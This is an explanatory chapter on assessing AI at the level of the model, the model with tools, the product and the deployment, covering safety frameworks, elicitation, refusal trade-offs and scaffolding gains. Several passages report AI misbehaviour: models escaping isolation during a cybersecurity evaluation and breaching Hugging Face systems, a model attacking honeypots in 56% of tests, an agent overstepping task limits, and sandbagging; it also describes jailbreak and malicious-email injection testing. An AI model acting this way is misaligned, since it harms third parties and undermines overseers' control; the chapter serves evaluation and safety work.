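# Model-level and system-level assessment of deployed AI

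## What can be assessed: the model, the model with tools, the product and the deployment

Many AI products run on a general-purpose model, a large neural network that can write, translate, program and answer questions, and that companies can adapt to many uses. Developers, governments and independent testers assess these models for risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, or leading a doctor who relies on the model to make worse decisions.

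Testers may study the trained network by itself, the network together with software that lets it act, the finished product, or the product as particular people use it. The *unit of assessment* is whichever of these a test result or risk rating applies to, and testers often can't learn much about one unit from a result about another. To show the differences, this section follows a language model called Larch through all four forms. Larch and the company that trains it are fictional, but real companies work in much the same way.

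### The model

Larch starts as a network of simple processing nodes with a number, called a *weight*, on each connection between them. During training, the network processes an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The company then trains Larch further on a smaller and more specific set of data, which is called *fine-tuning*. It does this to make Larch follow instructions and refuse some requests, such as requests for malware.

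When training ends, the company has a very large file of numbers, which is the model. It takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot look anything up, run the code it writes or keep notes from one conversation to the next. The company controls the file and who may run it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "model safety evaluations" for tests that look only at a model's outputs. Testers can use them to find out whether the model can perform a given task, how accurate its answers are, where it reliably fails and how it compares with last year's model. They can learn much of this from a fixed set of exam questions.

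If the company posts the file of weights for anyone to download, Larch becomes an *open-weight* model, and anyone who downloads it can run it, fine-tune it again and remove its refusals. (*Open source* is a stricter term that also covers things like the training data and code.) The company can instead keep the file on its own servers and sell access through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send Larch requests and receive its answers.

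### The model with tools

Next, the company's engineers write a program that passes Larch's output to a web browser and to a sealed-off computer where code can run, feeds the results back to Larch as new input, stores notes, and repeats the cycle until the job is finished. Such software is called *scaffolding* or a harness, and a model that uses it to pursue a goal is an AI agent.

Larch can do more with tools, even though its weights are unchanged. Given the source code of a server program and a request to find security flaws, the bare model can only read the code and guess. With tools, it can run the program, watch it crash, and try something else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says of its members' own tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a model with internet access and other tools will perform differently on the same test from a model without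 them, and that a model that falls short with today's tools may succeed with later ones.

So a claim about what Larch can do always depends partly on how hard somebody tried to draw that ability out. This effort is called *elicitation*, and it includes better prompts, better scaffolding, more computing time per question and sometimes extra fine-tuning. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to testing with its highest-capability settings, the best scaffolding available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Testers use such a version, called a *helpful-only model*, to measure ability without refusals hiding it. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

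The company now has less control over how Larch is set up. It wrote one set of scaffolding, but customers who reach Larch through the API write their own, and some of it will be better. The company's test score applies only to Larch with the company's tools. Still, assessors can now ask whether Larch can finish a long job that it could previously only describe, how much each tool adds, and what Larch does with access that the task did not require.

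That last question can matter during the test itself, because a model with tools can do damage in a laboratory, before it has any customers. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations. Its models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their abilities. The models got around the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that nobody had instructed them to target.

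### The product

The company now builds a chat service, Larch Chat. It adds a web page, user accounts, standing instructions that Larch receives before every conversation, and limits on which tools Larch may use. It also adds *safeguards*, which are measures that limit the harm a capable model can do. One is a filter, a smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the worst of them. Another is monitoring, which flags accounts whose requests look like preparation for a crime. The refusals that the company trained into Larch earlier are also a safeguard, but they are part of the weights and are copied with them, while the filter runs on the company's servers. Neither is sure to remain effective if outsiders obtain the weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, warns that release or unauthorised modification of weights may let people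 remove any safeguards, whether the developer trained them into the model or deployed them alongside it.

Bengio and colleagues use ChatGPT to distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. EU law also uses "system" for what this section calls a product.

The company that trained Larch also owns Larch Chat, so it controls the weights, the tools and the filter. In other products, several firms often share that control. A software firm might build a customer-service bot on Larch through the API, writing its own instructions and choosing its own filter, or none. If a model's weights are open, another firm may host it; OpenAI calls companies that host and run models "inference providers".

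Testers with access to the product can measure how often its filter catches dangerous requests, how often it blocks legitimate ones, such as a toxicologist's question about nerve agents, and how long a determined person needs to find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. They can't measure these by testing the weights alone, because the weights don't include the filter or the user accounts.

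Most of what the public learns about such tests comes from a *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A card can mix results from several units, such as an exam score for the model and a jailbreak rate for the product. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a system card with each new release and a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Report covers all the company's public models together and must combine abilities, threats and safeguards into an overall judgment of risk.

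### The deployment

A hospital buys Larch Chat, connects it to patient records and lets ward staff use it to draft discharge letters and check drug doses. The weights, tools and filter are unchanged. The deployment adds patients, nurses at the end of a night shift, a local rule that a pharmacist signs off unusual doses, and staff who may or may not follow that rule. Bengio and colleagues similarly define a deployment environment as the use of a system together with its technical and institutional setting.

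The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the product, and the company that supplies it is the *provider*. The hospital decides who can log in, which records the product can read and who checks its answers. The provider decides when to replace the underlying model, and the hospital may have little say.

Assessing the deployment means testing whether the nurse notices when Larch gets a child's dose wrong, whether its letters leave out allergies more often than the letters junior doctors used to write, and whether patients do better or worse. CSET groups such tests as "contextual safety evaluations", which measure how a model affects users' behaviour, their decisions and the systems around them. The product's filter against weapons chemistry does not help here, because it addresses a different danger from the one the ward faces.

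Developers also deploy models internally, where their engineers use them before the public does, often with wider access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately, with sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders get access.

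### Ability, behaviour and harm

People who ask whether Larch is dangerous may want to know what it can do, what it will do when asked, or what harm results. Arguments about AI risk often go wrong because one person answers one of these questions and another takes it as the answer to a different one.

When a model refuses questions, its behaviour is easily mistaken for its ability. Suppose Larch answers 12 of 100 hard virology questions correctly and its helpful-only version answers 71. Both figures are sound, but the 12 mostly reflects refusals, so it measures behaviour, while the 71 measures ability and is probably an underestimate. A tester who saw only the 12 might conclude that Larch knows little virology, which is why the Frontier Model Forum lists checking low scores for refusals among good practices, along with checking for *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test. The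 opposite mistake is to treat ability as evidence of behaviour. If a helpful-only model explains how to culture a pathogen, that shows what the weights contain but not how Larch Chat responds to the same request.

The gap between ability and harm is wider, because harm also depends on what other people do. A *threat model* is a stated account of who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what access. One for Larch might describe a person with a biology degree and an ordinary Larch Chat account who wants to produce a known pathogen and needs a protocol, materials, laboratory skill and a way to avoid notice. Testers can use this account to identify which abilities matter. If the hard part is laboratory technique, a model that can diagnose a failed culture from a photograph may help this person a lot, while flawless recall of textbook virology would add little.

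Evaluators don't carry out attacks to test the whole chain, so they measure stand-ins. An *uplift study* compares people who attempt part of the task with a model's help against people who attempt it without. CSET cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND on planning biological attacks, in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. The models in that study are long out of date, so it is poor evidence about the danger of current ones. It still shows that a model can supply relevant answers while barely changing people's measured performance.

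Each question needs its own unit:

| Question | Unit that can answer it | What testers need |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | The model with scaffolding; the bare model gives only a floor | A helpful-only version, strong tools and serious elicitation |
| What will it do when asked? | The product, because settings and filters shape the response | The exact version that users get, and testers who try to defeat it |
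| What harm follows? | The deployment; before release, only an estimate | A threat model, real users or stand-ins for them, and a comparison group without the product |

Scaffolding can change a model's behaviour as well as its ability, and a hospital can create new behaviour by linking the product to its records. The table therefore gives the smallest unit that could be enough to assess, and a larger one may still be necessary.

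### Why safety frameworks start from ability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework based on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards or stop. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's equivalent covers AI systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines Google's Critical Capability Levels as levels at which models or systems may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", meaning without counting safeguards.

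Release decisions depend on how a model will be deployed and protected. OpenAI's safety group reviews the safeguards for a particular deployment and the risk that remains with them in place. Anthropic recommends that developers argue that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights. Google considers the scope of the deployment, since a small private trial may pose far less risk than a public launch.

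The split is practical because the company can measure Larch's abilities once, before any products exist, and use the result for all of them. Larch may end up in forty products, some of which nobody has thought of yet. A low result is especially useful because Google defines its critical levels as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, so by Google's reasoning a model well short of them is acceptable to deploy in any product. A high result is less conclusive because the company must then show that safeguards can hold. OpenAI notes in the change log to its framework that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

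A model also keeps its abilities when the protections around it fail. A thief who copies Larch's weights gets everything Larch can do and none of the company's filters or account checks. Changes to the product can undermine an earlier decision. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when the company turns on fine-tuning for an existing model or releases the model's weights, if the earlier reports on abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

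The split is not clean, because several thresholds that seem to be about models are about models with tools. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model". In September 2026, the company announced that Astra had become the first model to meet it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* made that finding conditional too, stating that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI's 2025 rules also call for safeguards during the development of a model with Critical capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. These rules may not last, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

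Other thresholds depend on use. One of Google's concerns whether a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" to the point where progress departs substantially from historical rates. Anthropic's list has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. No test of Larch's weights could show whether Larch had met that threshold. An assessor would have to find out who was using it, for what, and with which permissions.

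## Choosing what to assess

Some researchers think a model by itself is nearly always the wrong thing to test. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made the best-known case for this in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and it rests on the fact that little of an attacker's plan reaches the model. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. To make Larch refuse all phishing emails, its developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, including for honest marketing departments. Disinformation is similar.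 They cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask Larch for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing afterwards.

They also claimed that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts of a biological attack were getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or catching the disease, and spreading the result. A model might help with those steps, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model could be certain not to help only by refusing all bioengineering questions.

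Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses for phishing. They did not call testing or training models useless, and they allowed exceptions such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whoever asks for it. They had also listed sexual images of people who have not consented, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone consented. Many developers block all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff.

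This concession matters, because it means that a defence inside the model can be worth having even when the model lacks context. It depends on what refusing costs. Let *p* be the share of requests of some type that come from people who will do harm, *H* the average harm that a refusal prevents in those cases, and *B* what an honest user loses when the model refuses. Refusing all requests of that type is worthwhile when

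pH > (1 − p)B

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 requests for a persuasive email serves a fraud that costs the victim $500, and that a refusal costs an honest user $1. Refusing saves an average of 5 cents per request and costs about a dollar, so it does more harm than good. Now suppose one in 10,000 requests for help making a virus spread more easily through the air comes from someone who would use it, with an expected harm of $10 million, and that a refusal costs an honest scientist $100. Refusing saves an average of $1,000 per request and costs about $100, so it is worthwhile even though the model has no more context than it had about the email.

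Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support it. The remaining dispute is over how many types of request resemble the email and how many resemble the virus. O'Keefe's claim is also about where to put defences, so it doesn't settle what an assessor should test.

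A company can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that developers verify users, for instance by checking their institutional affiliation, because an adversary can easily fabricate any context that appears only in the request. The safety system would sort the model's outputs into risk categories and combine this with what the company knows about the user. In the inequality above, verification changes *p*. OpenAI does something similar with Astra, applying a more conservative refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk and refusing approved security professionals less often in authorised defensive work. A refusal rate for Astra is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what sort of account was tested.

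### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who certify machines have long assessed them in context, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this *downstream* safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and trace it back through the failures that could cause it to basic faults, such as a sticking valve. They then add controls until the risk is acceptable. *Upstream* safety is the work that AI developers do on a model's general abilities and guardrails, mostly without a particular use in mind.

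Testing a humanoid robot alone can't establish which controls it needs, because they depend on where it is used. In a care home, it needs limits on the force it can apply to frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, maintenance staff are probably most at risk, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

They also describe what happens when engineers analyse a part without fixing its use. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric vehicles. A car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. Covering all these possibilities was more complex than analysing an actual design. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a motor, so a developer can't cover them all. This helps explain why developers test abilities instead.

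McDermid and colleagues want upstream and downstream assessment to inform each other. Upstream testers would describe general ways in which models fail, and downstream engineers would work out what each one means in a particular setting. For example, models often do worse when inputs differ from their training data. For a self-driving car that crosses from France into Germany, engineers would check whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this systematically for general-purpose models, and McDermid and colleagues present it as a research problem.

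### When the model can do the whole task

In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, a human holds the plan and gives the model harmless-looking pieces of it. That was a fair picture in early 2024. In one of OpenAI's 2026 tests, on recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. An agent doing such work has the target, the method and the results in its input, so much less of the context is missing.

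A hired security tester and a criminal may run identical commands, and the model still can't check the contract that authorises the tester. So this part of the 2024 argument still holds for capable agents, and it is a good reason for OpenAI to vet the people who get Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

The claim about bottlenecks holds up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, but nobody should apply that finding to a model like Astra. In biology, the bottleneck remains as long as people have to do the physical work. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology covers the case where it would disappear because a model connected to laboratory equipment could complete the whole process without a person. Narayanan and Kapoor did foresee the need to watch for such changes, and wanted testers to give early warning if AI could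 automate a whole cyberattack, from scanning social media to hiding the traces.

Harm can also occur when nobody intends it, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and OpenAI's follow-up test supports this. The company took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Both models took the same test, so the difference must come mostly from the models and is best described as a model-level safety property.

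The system mattered too, because OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. O'Keefe's view fits this evidence better than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does.

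Upstream and downstream are harder to separate for such models, because developers need to analyse the hazards of their own test environments, much as an engineer would analyse those of a factory. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described isolating its research workloads more strictly after the break-in, and said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

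### When the weights are public

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that if defences belong outside the model, open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. They noted that closed models do have one advantage, since the company can monitor queries. Judging an account from hundreds of queries is much easier than judging a single request, and the fear of suspension or prosecution may deter some people.

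Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer rely on its monitoring, filters or account checks. Email scanners work as well as before, so building defences where attacks land is even more important for open models. Openness makes little difference only for harms that the developer's monitoring would not have stopped.

The developer of an open model still controls what goes into the weights before release. Users can train refusals out again, so the most useful safeguards are those that keep a dangerous ability out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum lists filtering the training data and "unlearning" particular knowledge among them. The developer's safety case therefore depends heavily on what the model itself can do once someone has removed its refusals. O'Keefe's claim that some interventions belong at the model level still holds, though refusal training is no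 longer a good example for open models.

Developers of open models can't do downstream analysis for users they don't know about, but a hospital that runs an open version of Larch can do it for its own wards.

### A procedure for choosing the unit

The assessor should start by writing down the claim the assessment is meant to support. "Larch is safe" is too vague to test. "A person with an ordinary Larch Chat account can't get a usable protocol for a known pathogen" is easier to test because it specifies a user, a product and an outcome.

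The assessor should next ask who will have access to the object and what they can change. A chat user can change only the prompt and a few settings. An API customer can add tools, and someone with the weights can retrain the model. If the threat model covers people who were never meant to have access, such as thieves, the assessor should include them too. When the object is an agent, the assessor should also include the agent itself, which may be able to alter its own surroundings.

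Only then should the assessor pick the unit. The post *AI as systems not just models* gives a helpful way to think about it. A model can't take a test without some system around it, even if that is only a prompt and a rule for choosing among its answers, and developers tune that system to get a good score. The reported score is therefore roughly a maximum:

reported score of model *m* ≈ the highest score of any system *s* in *S(m)*

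Here *S(m)* is the set of all systems that someone could build on *m*. A claim that Larch can't do something is a claim that this maximum falls below some level. Testing one weak system is little evidence for this claim, because a stronger one may exist. Evaluators need to test the strongest system the adversary could build. More access usually enlarges the set, which can raise the maximum but not lower it, so a result for chat users doesn't cover people who have the weights. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should match their effort to the expected access, and fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights.

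The threat model limits what testers have to try. If the adversary is a biology graduate working alone, testers do not need to build what a state laboratory could. Even so, McDermid and colleagues doubt that an argument from inability can be very strong while nobody fully understands how these models work, because it depends on the skill of the people who tried and failed to elicit the capability.

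A claim that a safeguard works is about the system the company ships, so testers need the same model version, standing instructions, filter settings, tools and type of account that users will have. Testing a better filter that the company has not yet turned on does not show that the shipped safeguard works, and neither does testing the same filter in front of a different model.

Showing that Larch can do the task is easier than showing that it can't, because one convincing demonstration is enough if the adversary could reproduce the setup.

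OpenAI's framework lists several claims a company might make about its safeguards, including that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitors catch misuse, that only trustworthy people get access, and that the system's design stops the model from causing harm. The table applies the procedure to these claims and two others.

| Claim | Who holds it and what they can change | What to test |
|---|---|---|
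| Larch can't help a novice make a known pathogen | Anyone in the threat model; possibly everything | Helpful-only Larch with the best available tools, fine-tuned if the weights may get out |
| Larch Chat resists jailbreaks | Account holders; prompts and settings | Larch Chat exactly as shipped, against skilled attackers |
| Monitoring stops misuse in time | Account holders; prompts and the number of accounts | The live monitoring system, including the staff who respond to alerts |
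| Only trustworthy people get access | Applicants; what they say about themselves | The vetting process, since tests of Larch are irrelevant |
| A Larch agent can't do damage because of its restricted permissions | The agent; anything its permissions and their flaws allow | The exact permissions and network settings, with a capable model trying to get round them |
| Larch's discharge letters are as accurate as those of junior doctors | Ward staff; how they use and check the letters | The hospital deployment, with a comparison group |

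### When a change creates a new object

An assessment goes out of date when the object changes, so a developer needs a rule for when to start again. Section 3.2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, applies when a launch or a change to a product could plausibly bring OpenAI to a capability threshold, and the company has no safeguards report that already deals with the risks. It gives these examples:

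- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents for internal use only
- any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as fine-tuning access, released weights or major new features, if it means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates, or smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

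OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides unclear cases.

The rule is about deployments, so the same weights can need assessing more than once. Opening Larch to fine-tuning doesn't immediately change its weights, but it lets customers build systems that the original testers never tried. A new agent has a similar effect because it may succeed where the old scaffolding failed. The list also helps avoid unnecessary assessments. OpenAI doesn't ordinarily require additional safety measures for a compressed or fine-tuned version of a model it has already found to be below its "High" threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

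The rule has weak points. The company itself judges whether a change is "significant" and whether old reports still "reasonably" apply. Several small changes might also add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review.

OpenAI did a partial reassessment when it launched "dots" in September 2026. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and they work across email, text messages and Slack. In an appendix to Astra's system card, OpenAI reused the model's ratings of High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, but it tested the new agent's behaviour and safeguards. Testers sent dots 16,600 malicious emails mixed in with harmless ones, and none led to an unauthorised action. A filter for the riskiest hacking requests blocked 87.5% of them in dots and 85% in OpenAI's existing coding agent, so there was little sign that it worked less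 well in dots.

One of the new tests found a problem that tests of shorter tasks would probably have missed. OpenAI gave dots a sequence of related jobs in which the limits of its authority often changed without the user saying so. Dots committed no severe violations but sometimes went moderately beyond its task, for example by carrying information from one job into an unrelated one. This happened in 8.6% of samples with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten.

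It is less clear that OpenAI was right to reuse both ability ratings. Astra already had the highest cybersecurity rating, so a new test could not have raised it. Its biology rating was one level lower, and the highest level depends partly on what a model can do when connected to tools and equipment. Reusing the biology rating is sound if the original tests gave Astra tools at least as good as those in dots, and at least as much time. The appendix reports no new biology test, so readers have to check the description of the original tests.

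### Testing too small or too large a unit

An assessor tests too small a unit when the test leaves out something the claim covers. Suppose Larch fails a hacking exam taken without tools, and its developer concludes that customers can't use it to hack. Some API customers will give it tools, so the exam doesn't support the conclusion. The unit can also be too small because it covers only part of a threat model. Narayanan and Kapoor made this complaint about an early OpenAI study of biological threats, which compared people who used a language model with people who used only the internet. They liked the comparison, but pointed out that an attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment, and that the study did not show whether AI helps people get them.

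This error usually makes a product look safer than it is, but it can also make it look less safe. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. The tests in the system card left out the filters that run in production, so they don't show that 8.5% of such attacks succeed against the product. McDermid and colleagues observe that jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent seem very far from the one failure in a million operations that safety engineers may aim for, but they add that the comparison depends on the context of use.

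One sign that a published report assessed too small a unit is a claim that the model "cannot" do something, with no account of the tools, the number of attempts or any fine-tuning. Another is low scores from a version that still refuses requests. The product may also have gained features since the tests, so the dates are worth comparing.

An assessor tests too large a unit when the claim is about one part but other parts included in the test could explain the result. Larch Chat's filter, like refusals, can hide Larch's capabilities, so a low score for the product is weak evidence of what a thief could do with the weights. Similarly, a successful trial in a hospital where pharmacists check every dose is weak evidence that Larch is accurate, or that the trial would succeed in a hospital without those checks.

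Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, so a reader should be suspicious of an ability score that comes from the ordinary public version. For the same reason, an absence of known incidents since launch is weak evidence about ability. A reader should also be suspicious of a report that gives one pass rate for all the safeguards together, with no account of what happens when one fails. Good reports identify the version that produced each result. OpenAI notes that some of Astra's hacking scores come from the access level for vetted defenders, not the default product, so they are evidence about ability and not about what an ordinary user can do.

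The quickest check is often to compare the subject of the results with the subject of the conclusion. If the results are about "the model" and the conclusion is about "users", the report needs an argument to connect them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to expect that developers testing their own models for misuse will underestimate the danger more often than they overestimate it. A developer that builds the strongest attack system it can might discover a danger it can't prevent, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. This gives it an incentive to test with a weaker system, so claims that a model "cannot" do something deserve more trust when outsiders have tried to disprove them with their own tools.

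## Measuring a model with scaffolding and tools

Testers can raise a model's score substantially without retraining it by rewording the prompt, connecting tools, or letting the model try again. These methods work for different reasons. An assessor needs to know the reason for a gain because it affects who else could get the same gain, on which tasks, and at what cost.

### How each addition raises a score

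A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the wording of a question affects the answer. If a tester puts a few solved problems ahead of a new one, Larch can pick up the format and the kind of reasoning that scores well on the test. Asking Larch to work step by step also helps. Larch writes in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and everything it has written becomes input for the next token. It can therefore use earlier steps to work out later ones, and may get a sum right over six lines that it would get wrong if it answered in a single line.

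A larger budget of time or tokens extends this effect, because Larch can try a second approach, check its result, or abandon a plan that isn't working. Many models now have a setting for how much they reason before they answer.

Tools take over work that the model does badly, as a calculator does with arithmetic. On long tasks, the feedback from tools probably matters more. Suppose breaking into a test network takes 50 steps, and Larch gets each one right 98% of the time. If any mistake ends the attempt, Larch succeeds about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If error messages let it notice and repair half of its mistakes, it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

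Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the model's input. The model then has to understand a fact but doesn't need to have memorised it, and it can use documents written after its training ended. Assessors of dangerous abilities should interpret this gain carefully, since a user with a search engine might have found the same documents without the model.

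Memory matters because a model's *context window* limits how much text it can take in at once. When the record of a long task outgrows the window, the scaffolding can drop the oldest messages, let the model keep notes, or replace the older part of the record with a summary (*compaction*). A model that loses its earlier conclusions has to work them out again.

Repeated attempts help when somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

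chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. A hacker can tell which attempt worked, because the exploit either opens the server or doesn't. Someone with 100 versions of a laboratory protocol would have to run the experiments to find out which one works. Scaffolding can partly solve this problem by using another model to rate the candidates, or by submitting the most common answer, which works if correct answers agree and wrong ones differ. If Larch misunderstands the task in the same way every time, the attempts are not independent, and 100 are little better than one.

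Fine-tuning for the task is the only addition here that changes the model's weights. The model has usually picked up much of the relevant knowledge in its original training, and a short round of further training teaches it to apply that knowledge in the form the task needs, or to use a particular tool.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a programming test may be very different achievements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Take a model that its developer trained with an amount of computing *C*, and measure its score. Add the enhancement and measure again. Then estimate *C′*, the amount of computing that would train a plain model of the same family to the higher score. The gain is

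compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. Both training runs should use compute efficiently, since otherwise part of the apparent gain comes from the starting model being poorly trained.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. Such cases give a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

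| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step working | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Toolformer's five tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text | Over 43 on one word-prediction test, lower on others | Up to 1.1 times |
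| An agent that learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned science and maths text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement as enhancements such as tools and scaffolding. Most of the enhancements it surveyed were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These results come from models released in 2023 or earlier and aren't a reliable guide to current ones. Developers have since built some of the techniques into training, so today's models already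 have part of the gain before a tester adds anything.

The unit is also easy to misread. Suppose scores rise by *b* points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An enhancement that adds *d* points then has a gain of 10^(*d*/*b*). A seven-point improvement has a gain of about 5 if *b* is 10, but more than 3,000 if *b* is 2. A huge gain may therefore mean that extra training did little for that task. This is probably why fine-tuning a model to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language tests. The calculation doesn't work for some tools, since no amount of training can give a model today's date.

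Even so, two of the findings are useful to testers. First, combining enhancements can increase the gain. The model fine-tuned on cleaned text had a gain of over 67 on maths, which rose to over 2,000 when it also submitted its most common answer. Second, some techniques work only once a model is large enough, so a tester should retry them on each new model even if they did nothing for the last one.

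### One model and three scores

ARC-AGI-3 provides much more recent evidence of what scaffolding can do. Its two-dimensional puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains how the human baseline was set. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. An AI scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline. This is a demanding standard, because OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

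In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for official scores. This was surprising because the same model had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

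OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning and compacting context instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI found the problem by reading the model's attempts, a good habit for any tester whose result doesn't match what a model can do elsewhere.

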